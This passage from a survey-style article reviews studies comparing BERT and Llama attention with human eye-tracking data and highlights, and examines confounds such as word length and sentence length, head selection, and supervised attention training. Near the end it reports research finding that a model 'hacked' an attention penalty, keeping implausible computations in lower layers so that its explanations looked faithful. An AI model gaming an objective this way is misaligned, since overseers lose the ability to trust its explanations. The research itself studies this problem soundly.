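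Real data show the same problem. In Hollenstein and Beinborn's study, word length correlated with reading time at 0.69 for the novel and 0.75 for the other sentences, compared with 0.54 and 0.68 for BERT's saliency. Morger and colleagues found correlations with word length of 0.85 in German and 0.61 in Russian, again higher than for any model score. For film reviews, Brandl and colleagues got better results from English word frequencies than from attention flow.

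BERT doesn't receive the letters of a word, but long words tend to be rare, and the model learns a lot about word frequency. This is likely to affect attention in the first layer, which computes its weights from the tokens and their positions alone, before any information has passed between words. The key for "cold" is therefore the same whether the food or the weather is cold, if the word is in the same position. When researchers average the attention that "cold" receives from all positions, they largely measure how much attention the word attracts in general. That average can follow word frequency closely, but it can hardly show whether "cold" matters to the verdict on a particular restaurant.

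Readers and models could also both favour content words over function words without agreeing on which content words matter. This would produce a high correlation over the whole sentence but low correlations among nouns or verbs, as Brandl and colleagues found for attention flow. Correlations within one class of words tend to be lower anyway, because the words differ less, but those for the E-Z Reader were not nearly as low.

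Reading for a purpose provides a more direct test, and attention matched eye movements less closely when readers had a reason to look for important words. In one part of ZuCo, a widely used eye-tracking dataset, people had to decide whether each sentence contained a particular kind of relation. This task should have drawn their eyes to the words that settled the question and brought looking time closer to judged importance. In Bensemann and colleagues' study, the correlation between looking time and BERT's first-layer attention fell from 0.72 in ordinary reading to 0.32 in this task. In Brandl and colleagues' 48 sentences, which people read both ways, the correlation with attention flow fell from 0.69 to 0.62, and the correlations with the E-Z Reader and word frequency also fell.

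Brandl and colleagues also tested whether scores that resemble gaze identify the words a model needs to predict the correct label. They gave trained BERT classifiers the words of each sentence one at a time, most important first, and measured how quickly the probability of the correct label rose. It rose fastest when the words were ordered by importance scores from two small networks, though these scores matched reading times much less closely than attention flow did. A score can therefore resemble gaze without reliably identifying the words that determine a label.

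### Llama and other decoders

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, compared Llama with Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of Llama trained to follow instructions. They avoided much of the length problem by counting how often readers' eyes jumped back from one word to an earlier one, instead of measuring how long they looked at each word. The 52 native and 56 non-native speakers of English read five science articles one sentence at a time.

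For each layer, Gao and colleagues fitted a regression that combined the attention of all heads to predict each reader's jumps. They divided the share of variance it explained by the share that the average reader explained. These are the results for each model's best layer:

| Model | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama 7B | 53.0% | 62.4% |
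| Alpaca 7B | 52.5% | 61.7% |
| Vicuna 7B | 51.9% | 61.2% |
| Llama 65B | 64.1% | 70.1% |

The attention of larger models resembled readers' eye movements more closely, and training to follow instructions slightly reduced the resemblance. Readers differ so much from one another that the average native speaker's jumps explained only 15.6% of the variance in an individual's. The models' percentages look high because they are relative to that figure. Llama 65B scored 64.1%, which means that its attention explained about 10% of the variance.

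Gao and colleagues also predicted readers' jumps from three fixed patterns: attention to the first word, to the previous word and to the word itself. These explained 4.7% of the variance for native speakers and 8.9% for non-native speakers, which corresponds to scores of about 30% and 36% on the same scale. GPT-2's attention was only slightly better than these patterns, which ignore what the words mean, while Llama's was clearly better. However, the regression was fitted to find the best combination of heads for each reader, so the result doesn't apply to a published map of average attention.

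Lopez-Cardona and colleagues compared attention in about 18 encoders, decoders and reward models (models trained to score responses) with the reading times of people who read chatbot responses. Encoders matched the reading times better than decoders, and newer versions of Llama matched them less well than Llama 2. Training on human preferences did not consistently improve the match. The reward models' attention matched the reading times better when the models, like the readers, were given the prompt as well as the response. In this dataset too, longer words took longer to read, with a correlation of 0.43 between word length and total reading time.

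Mouratidi and Poesio provide the most direct comparison between an encoder and a recent decoder. They used the base-sized BERT and Llama 3.1-8B, neither of them trained further for the task, and the ZuCo recordings of 12 native English speakers. In normal reading, people read 300 sentences and answered a question after each. In task-specific reading, they checked 407 sentences for a particular relation. Mouratidi and Poesio put similar instructions in front of each sentence for the models. Averaged over several gaze measures, the correlations were:

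| Score from the model | Normal reading | Task-specific reading |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, first-layer attention | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| BERT, attention flow | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| BERT, saliency | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Llama, second-layer attention | 0.40 | Similar |
| Llama, attention flow | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| Llama, saliency | 0.27 | 0.18 |

Llama's correlation was close to zero in the first layer, peaked in the second, then fell before rising somewhat towards the end. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, who also included Llama 3.1-8B, found instead that decoders generally matched readers best in the middle and upper layers. Researchers therefore have no agreed layer from which to take a decoder's attention, and choosing the best one after seeing the results makes the match look better than it would if the layer were chosen in advance.

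Mouratidi and Poesio then used regressions to test whether attention predicts gaze beyond what simpler properties of the words predict. The basic regressions used word length, word frequency, whether a word was a function or content word, and its surprisal, which is higher when the model gave the word a lower probability. Other regressions added one of the three scores from the table above. They tested the regressions on a fifth of the data, which they had not used for fitting.

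For BERT, adding any of the three scores significantly improved the predictions. Attention flow helped most, and the regressions that included it explained about half of the variance in gaze. BERT's scores were stronger predictors than any of the word properties. For Llama, raw attention and saliency also improved the predictions, but attention flow mostly didn't. Regressions with Llama's raw attention explained 30 to 40% of the variance. In task-specific reading, word length was about as strong a predictor as Llama's raw attention, and neither flow nor saliency contributed significantly.

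These results are the best evidence that attention's match with gaze goes beyond word length and frequency, but they don't show that the rest of the match reflects which words readers consider important. BERT's attention was still strongly related to word properties, and was higher for long, rare and content words. A linear regression may not completely remove the influence of these properties if the true relationship is curved. Llama's attention was most closely related to surprisal, and readers also slow down at surprising words, whether or not those words matter to the question they have to answer.

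Mouratidi and Poesio suggest that BERT matches readers better than Llama because it can use context on both sides of a word, or because it is much smaller (110 million parameters, compared with 8 billion). Their comparison can't separate the two explanations. *An Eye Opener Regarding Task-Based Text Gradient Saliency* (Wu, Bolliger and colleagues, 2024) found that older and smaller decoders came closer to encoders. In models trained on sentiment, saliency correlated with reading times at 0.55 for GPT-2 Large and 0.61 for the base-sized BERT. Saliency here measured each word's influence on the sentiment label rather than on the next word, which may be one reason the correlations were higher than Llama's.

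### How preparing the data changes the correlation

To compare attention with gaze, researchers have to average over readers and heads, combine word pieces and decide how to handle special markers. Averaging over readers removes individual habits and raises the correlation. In Wu and colleagues' study, BERT's saliency correlated at 0.61 with the average reader, but at an average of 0.41 with individual readers.

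Differences in sentence length can also greatly inflate the correlation between reading times and attention. Researchers usually convert both measures into shares of each sentence's total, so the average share is 0.25 in a four-word sentence and 0.05 in a twenty-word sentence. If they then pool the words from all sentences, words in short sentences have high shares of both, and the two correlate even if the model spreads its attention evenly. Bensemann and colleagues pooled words this way. They removed one-word sentences because these inflated the correlation, but two-word and three-word sentences also inflate it, though less.

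This may explain why Bensemann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 for the English novel, while Morger and colleagues, who calculated a correlation for each sentence and then averaged, found about 0.5. When Bensemann and colleagues used shares of each paragraph, many of their correlations became much weaker. For the last layer of XLNet, another bidirectional transformer, the correlations on two sets of passages had been 0.43 and 0.33, but neither was statistically significant with paragraph shares.

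The regressions are open to the same objection. In Morger and colleagues' Dutch data, last-layer attention had matched reading times poorly within sentences, yet it explained 51% of the variance in reading shares, almost as much as first-layer attention (53%) and far more than word length (15%). A likely reason is that attention shares, unlike word length, carry information about sentence length. Mouratidi and Poesio's regressions didn't include sentence length either, so it could also account for part of attention's apparent contribution there.

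Another problem is that the model splits some words into pieces. Suppose "unsatisfying" becomes three pieces that each receive 0.03 of the attention. Adding them gives the word 0.09, while taking the average or the maximum gives 0.03. Adding therefore favours long and rare words, which readers also look at longest. Wu and colleagues added the pieces' saliency scores, and even the scores from a BERT with random parameters had a correlation of 0.24 with reading times in the sentiment task. Something other than learned language must have produced that correlation, possibly the number of pieces.

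In decoders, averaging attention over all positions also favours the beginning of the sentence. In the invented review, scores that fall steadily from the first word to the last have a correlation of −0.35 with the reading times. Bensemann and colleagues left out left-to-right models because of this bias. Mouratidi and Poesio corrected Llama's attention flow for position, but suspected that the correction also weakened the useful signal. Jin and colleagues found that flow in Qwen3 ranks tokens almost entirely by position, which suggests that there may have been little signal to begin with.

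An attention sink on the first word can lower the correlation further. Suppose a map ranks all nine words of the review exactly by reading time, except that "The" comes first instead of second to last. The correlation falls from 1 to 0.53. In a sentence of twenty words, the same error would lower it to 0.74. Both values would be the same whether "The" received 30% or 90% of the attention, because a rank correlation uses only the order of the words. In Mouratidi and Poesio's test, the instructions came before the sentence, so the main sink was probably outside the words they compared.

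### Why the counts and the gaze studies seem to disagree

Markers and punctuation receive much of BERT's attention, yet its attention can have a correlation of 0.7 with human reading times. The main reason is that most researchers removed the markers before making the comparison. These are the steps that each study of attention reports:

| Study | Special markers | Pieces of a word | Punctuation |
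|---|---|---|---|
| Hollenstein and Beinborn | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Bensemann and colleagues | Dropped | Averaged | Not stated |
| Brandl and colleagues | First and last token of each sentence ignored | Highest value kept | Merged where the gaze data treat it as part of a word |
| Morger and colleagues | Dropped | Added | Not stated separately |
| Gao and colleagues | Start marker dropped | Added | Not stated |
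| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues | Dropped | Added | Usually part of the neighbouring word |
| Mouratidi and Poesio | Not stated | Highest value kept | Not stated |

Readers never see the markers, so there is no looking time to compare with the attention on the markers. Dropping them does not change how the other tokens rank by attention. But if the markers hold 80% of the attention, the correlation describes only how the model divides the remaining 20% among the words.

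Punctuation usually stays in the comparison, but it may be merged with the word before it. If the gaze data treat "cold," as one word, the attention on the comma counts towards "cold". Adding the values combines the attention on both, while keeping only the highest can replace the attention on "cold" with that on the comma. In the restaurant review, the words before the comma and the full stop are "cold" and "wonderful", which are content words with long reading times. Attention to punctuation could therefore make the model look more human-like, even though no reader would mark a comma as important.

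Correlations with gaze also depend on the layer. The highest mostly come from the first layer, whereas Clark and colleagues found that separators and punctuation received much of the attention in BERT's middle and last layers. A correlation of 0.7 in the first layer is therefore little evidence of how closely a heat map matches gaze if it is drawn from the last layer or still includes the separators.

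## Selecting heads and training attention to match people

Averaging attention over all heads can hide a single head that attends to the right word almost every time. Researchers have therefore searched for individual heads whose attention tracks grammatical relations or word importance, trained small networks to combine heads, and trained models so that their attention matches people's highlights. These methods can make attention match the words people mark much more closely. The evidence that the model's output then depends more on those words is mixed, and the most thorough test found little sign that it does.

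### Heads in BERT that follow grammar

Clark and colleagues tested each of BERT's 144 heads on *Wall Street Journal* sentences with labelled grammatical relations. For each word, they took the other word that received most of its attention as the head's guess, ignoring the markers. They compared the best head for each relation with a simple rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word, using whichever distance worked best:

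| Relation | Best head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Possessive and its noun | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Object and its preposition | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Adjective and its noun | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Subject and its verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

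Some heads clearly specialize, but for noun modifiers the best head is no better than always picking the next word, and no head is good at grammar in general. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier that combined all the heads, using word vectors to weight them. It linked 77% of words correctly, so the grammatical information is spread over many heads. Another head linked mentions of the same person or thing, picking out a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 52% for a rule that matches the main word and 69% for a more elaborate set of rules.

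These heads follow grammar, which is different from importance. In the restaurant review, the determiner head would presumably link "the" to "staff", which is grammatically correct but doesn't explain a positive label. The accuracy figures also don't show whether BERT uses these links when it classifies a review.

### Heads that follow what a model puts in a summary

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters to an LLM?*, looked for heads that follow importance, which they defined by the model's own choices. They asked seven language models to summarise each text ten times, in 10, 20 and so on up to 100 words. A word's importance is the share of those summaries that contain it:

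$$I(w)=\frac{\text{number of summaries containing } w}{10}$$

A word that remains even in the shortest summaries therefore gets a high score. Names and central events scored highest, and function words scored low.

For the attention analysis, the researchers gave the model each text with the request for a summary and, for each head, added up the attention each word received from all other positions. They measured how well each head's ten most-attended words matched the importance scores using NDCG@10, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and gives more credit for important words near the top. Some heads matched well on SAMSum, a collection of messenger conversations, but the match was weak on news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*.

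Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to properties of the datasets, such as document length and the style of the summaries. Length can also affect the measure. If ten words are equally important and the rest don't matter, a random ranking has an expected NDCG@10 of 0.50 in a 20-word conversation but 0.02 in a 500-word article. Some of the advantage on SAMSum may therefore come from its shorter texts.

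A head that matches these scores reflects the model's choices, which may differ from people's. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2025) found that what models treat as important when summarising correlates only weakly with human judgements. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (2026) points out that Zhou and colleagues used no human highlights. It also reports that an old word-frequency method agrees with readers half as much as a language model does, and argues that researchers should subtract the effects of position and length before claiming a match.

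### Why the best of many heads looks too good

When the best of hundreds of heads is chosen by its score, that score is partly due to chance. Suppose that all of BERT's 144 heads are no better than chance at ranking highlighted words above others, so that each has a true AUC of 0.50, and that a head's AUC varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.2. Over 20 texts, each head's average AUC then has a standard error of 0.2/√20, or about 0.045. If the heads' errors are independent, the highest average will be about 0.62, which is 2.6 standard errors above the true value. On new texts, the same head should score about 0.50.

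In practice the inflation is smaller because heads in the same layer often behave alike. It also shrinks as the number of texts grows. For the 819 SAMSum conversations and the 512 heads of the smallest Llama model in the summarisation study, the same calculation gives 0.52 for the best head, so a strong match there is unlikely to be luck. Luck also can't explain the gap of more than 40 percentage points for determiners in BERT.

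Picking a different head for each text is much worse. If each of 144 heads put its highest weight on a random word of the nine-word restaurant review, about 16 would put it on "wonderful", and someone looking for a convincing heat map could use any of them.

The remedy is to choose the head on one set of texts and report its score on another. Researchers can also repeat the whole selection on a model with random parameters, to see what score the procedure produces when the model has learned nothing. Zhou and colleagues used a control of this kind in a related experiment, where they trained simple classifiers to predict importance from the model's internal vectors. Vectors from the middle and later layers predicted it best.

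Researchers can also select heads by their effect on the output, without considering which words people would pick. *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?* (2025) replaced the outputs of individual heads while a model judged whether a document was relevant to a query. Most heads had almost no effect, but two had a much larger effect than the others. For heads that connect the query with the document, the pattern of effects closely resembled the pattern of attention scores, especially among the most influential heads. This is better evidence that a head's attention is informative than a match with human labels, because it comes from changing the model and measuring the result.

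*Thought Anchors* (2025) selects heads by how strongly they concentrate on a few earlier sentences of a model's written reasoning. It treats these sentences as only possibly important, because attention doesn't necessarily imply a causal link.

### Learning to predict highlights from attention

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) trained a small network to combine attention heads instead of choosing one, leaving BERT unchanged. For each token, the network receives 24 numbers from BERT's last layer. Each of the 12 heads supplies two, the attention from the classification marker to the token and the attention from the token back to the marker. The network has 16 hidden units and outputs the probability that a person would mark the token as important.

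Mihaila used three tasks: sentiment in film reviews (SST-2), grammatical errors (CoLA) and hate speech (HateXplain). He trained the network on two of them and tested it on the third, so it never saw highlights from the test task. The token F1 scores were:

| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Last-layer attention, averaged over heads | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
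| Best existing method | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| Trained network | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

The network did better than plain attention on all three tasks, but the result for CoLA is weak. The lower end of its 95% confidence interval is 0.389, barely above the random score, and random choices beat every existing method. The existing methods had to select a fixed number of tokens per text (15 for CoLA), while the trained network could select any number. Many CoLA sentences are shorter than 15 tokens, so the existing methods may often have selected whole sentences, which would explain why they all scored between 0.32 and 0.36. On a measure that uses only the ranking of the tokens, the network came first on SST-2, but some gradient-based methods were slightly better on the other two tasks.

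SST-2 and CoLA have no human highlights for single words, so Mihaila had Claude 3.5 Sonnet mark the important words in about 8,400 training examples, after adjusting the instructions using small sets marked by people. According to the main text, two people independently annotated the test sets, but according to the appendix, they verified a subset of Claude's highlights. If they were checking its suggestions, they may have accepted words they would not have marked themselves. The score for HateXplain is the most informative, because that test compared the network's choices with words that people had marked, and the network had learned only from Claude's highlights.

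These scores measure only agreement with people, and one of Mihaila's results shows how much that can differ from faithfulness. On HateXplain, a version that used only the attention from each token to the marker scored 0.503, more than the full network. In BERT's last layer, this attention can't affect the label, because it changes only the vectors of the other tokens and the classifier uses only the marker's vector. The network can therefore predict people's highlights from weights that had no influence on the prediction it is supposed to explain.

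Mihaila reports no deletion test. He prefers agreement with people as a standard because deleting words produces unnatural text, but that problem with deletion doesn't make agreement evidence of which words BERT used.

### Attention inside other explanation methods

By contrast, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, tested faithfulness and left a study with human judges for later. They built attention into Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a group's result among its members. A token's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the result across all the groups of tokens it could join.

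Computing this for a transformer normally requires running the model on many versions of the text. Eggen and colleagues replaced those runs with a quantity they could calculate from the attention weights and their gradients:

$$M_{ij}=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^{\ell h}_{ij}\,\max\!\left(0,\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^{\ell h}_{ij}}\right)$$

Here A is the attention weight from position i to token j in head h of layer ℓ, and y is the model's score for the predicted class. A weight counts only if increasing it would raise that score. This removes a lot of attention that has no effect, such as most attention to separators.

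They tested several versions on BERT models trained to classify film reviews and news, masking the highest-scoring tokens or keeping only those. The versions that used attention weights without gradients were notably worse. The best new version, which uses only the attention from the classification marker, was about as faithful as SHAP but needs only one forward and one backward pass instead of many runs of the model. Its improvement over plain attention comes from the gradients, and the Shapley calculation contributes little. Each token adds the same amount to every group, so the result is the marker's row of M, apart from scaling.

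Eggen and colleagues also used attention to weight a measure of how strongly a concept influences a model's output, but they tested that method only on images.

### Adding a penalty during training

The methods so far leave the model as it is. In supervised attention, researchers change the model by penalising attention that departs from human highlights:

$$L=L_{\text{label}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{attention}}$$

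The first term measures errors in the predicted label, and the second measures the distance between the attention weights and the highlights. The number λ sets how much the second term counts. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* uses the mean squared difference:

$$L_{\text{attention}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-r_i)^2$$

Here a is the attention from the classification marker to token i, and r is 1 for a highlighted token and 0 for any other. Five tokens from the restaurant review have weights of 0.40 for the comma, 0.25 for "wonderful", 0.15 for "the", 0.12 for "cold" and 0.08 for "food". If people highlighted "wonderful" and "cold", the penalty is 0.305. Putting 0.50 on each of those two words lowers it to 0.10. The penalty can't reach zero in this example because the weights have to sum to 1.

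The researchers applied this penalty to a single head of BERT, head 7 in layer 8, with λ set to 10. They used it only for posts labelled as offensive or hateful. The table compares the result with two BERT models from the original HateXplain study, one of which already had a different form of attention supervision:

| Measure | BERT | BERT, earlier supervision | BERT, new penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
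| Accuracy | 0.690 | 0.698 | 0.696 |
| F1 for overlap of more than half | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.539 |
| Token F1 | 0.497 | 0.411 | 0.651 |
| Ranking of highlighted tokens | 0.778 | 0.626 | 0.753 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.424 | 0.417 |
| Sufficiency gap (lower is better) | 0.057 | 0.160 | −0.013 |

Accuracy hardly changed, and the overlap with human highlights rose sharply. But the ranking score, which considers all the tokens rather than a selected set, was slightly lower than ordinary BERT's. The penalty seems to have made the selection of words clearer without improving their overall order. Fairness also got worse. The model's AUC for separating toxic from normal posts that mention identity groups was 0.714, compared with 0.762 for ordinary BERT.

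*Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) likewise found that supervision can make attention somewhat more plausible without reducing accuracy. It also found that attention matches people's judgments less well when the network mixes information between words more deeply.

Some researchers hope that highlights will also make a model better at its task. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested this with four small transformers on 14 versions of six datasets. They trained each model with and without a penalty for departing from the highlights in the last layer, then compared F1 scores. With the penalty, the average F1 over three runs improved in 6 of the 14 cases each for BERT and GPT-Neo, 7 for Pythia and 8 for ModernBERT. The clearest gain came when BERT had to recognise arguments on topics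 absent from its training data, where F1 rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics.

Kamp and colleagues tested whether human highlights help more when they contain enough information to predict the label by themselves, which they measured with the sufficiency gap. A small gap didn't reliably predict a benefit. For BERT, datasets with smaller gaps tended to benefit more, but the correlation (−0.49 across six datasets) was not significant. Among individual texts, those with the largest gaps often received better predictions than those with the smallest, the reverse of what the researchers had expected. They conclude that the gap largely reflects how the other words interact with the highlighted ones. Since they evaluated the human highlights and the models' F1 scores, their results don't show whether the trained attention became more faithful.

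### Does the model use the words it learns to highlight?

Training a model with a penalty for departing from human highlights directly pushes its attention weights toward those highlights. The model can lower the penalty by relying more on the highlighted words, or by shifting its attention weights to them while still using other words through other heads and layers. Pruthi and colleagues had already trained models that used certain words while giving them little attention, so a separate test of faithfulness is essential.

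*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* includes deletion tests, with mixed results. After training with the penalty, the most-attended words came closer to being sufficient for the label. But removing them lowered the model's confidence slightly less than in ordinary BERT (a comprehensiveness of 0.417 compared with 0.447), so the label hadn't come to depend more on them. The conflict between agreement with people and faithfulness was larger for Portuguese posts. All the methods were tested on BERTimbau, a Portuguese version of BERT, and the trained attention agreed with people better than LIME and SHAP did, with a token F1 of 0.745 compared with 0.67 to 0.68. But its comprehensiveness was only 0.454, compared with 0.846 for SHAP and 0.909 for LIME. LIME and SHAP explained a differently trained version of the model, so the comparison is not exact.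 Even so, these figures don't support the paper's general claim that its explanations are more faithful.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested the objection most directly. They trained an encoder on film reviews with a penalty on its last-layer attention, then checked whether methods the penalty did not target also moved towards the human highlights. If the model really relied more on those words, the other methods should detect it. Two of them, ALTI and DecompX, trace each word's contribution through all the layers. The table gives the AUC against human highlights, multiplied by 100 so that chance is 50, and the F1 score for the labels, also out of 100:

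| Training | Last-layer attention | Rollout | Gradient times input | ALTI | DecompX | Label F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 94.4 |
| Penalty on last-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 94.3 |
| Strict limit on last-layer attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 94.5 |
| Strict limit on rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 91.1 |

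The penalty raised the score of last-layer attention from below chance to 78.6. Of the four other methods, three had unchanged scores and ALTI's rose only a little. Agreement with people improved in the top layer but not in the layers below. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model had "hacked" the penalty by keeping the computations that people would find implausible in lower layers, where the penalty couldn't detect them.

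For the strict versions, they required the distance from the highlights to stay close to the lowest value they could reach in training. This constraint still had little effect on most other methods when applied to last-layer attention, but it raised agreement for every method when applied to attention rollout, which combines all the layers. Training can therefore make a model rely more on the words people mark, but here label F1 fell by about three points on the original task, and by one to two points on longer film reviews and on Yelp reviews that the model hadn't been trained on.

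The ordinary penalty on last-layer attention had instead raised F1 on those longer film reviews from 91.0 to 93.1. Other researchers had attributed such gains to the model learning to rely on sensible words. That explanation is doubtful, since the other methods showed hardly any such change.

The researchers tested one model on one task and inferred what it relied on from other explanation methods, not by deleting words. Those methods could all have missed the same change. But they detected a large change when the researchers constrained rollout, so they were not insensitive in general.

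The main evidence on the other side comes from an older paper, *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*. It found that on one sentiment corpus, training attention on human highlights also brought it closer to the words the model relied on, even with only a few highlighted examples. Before training, attention sometimes picked the highlighted word less often than chance. The paper acknowledges that a model may still make its predictions through a pathway separate from attention. In a transformer, penalizing one head or layer leaves many such pathways open.
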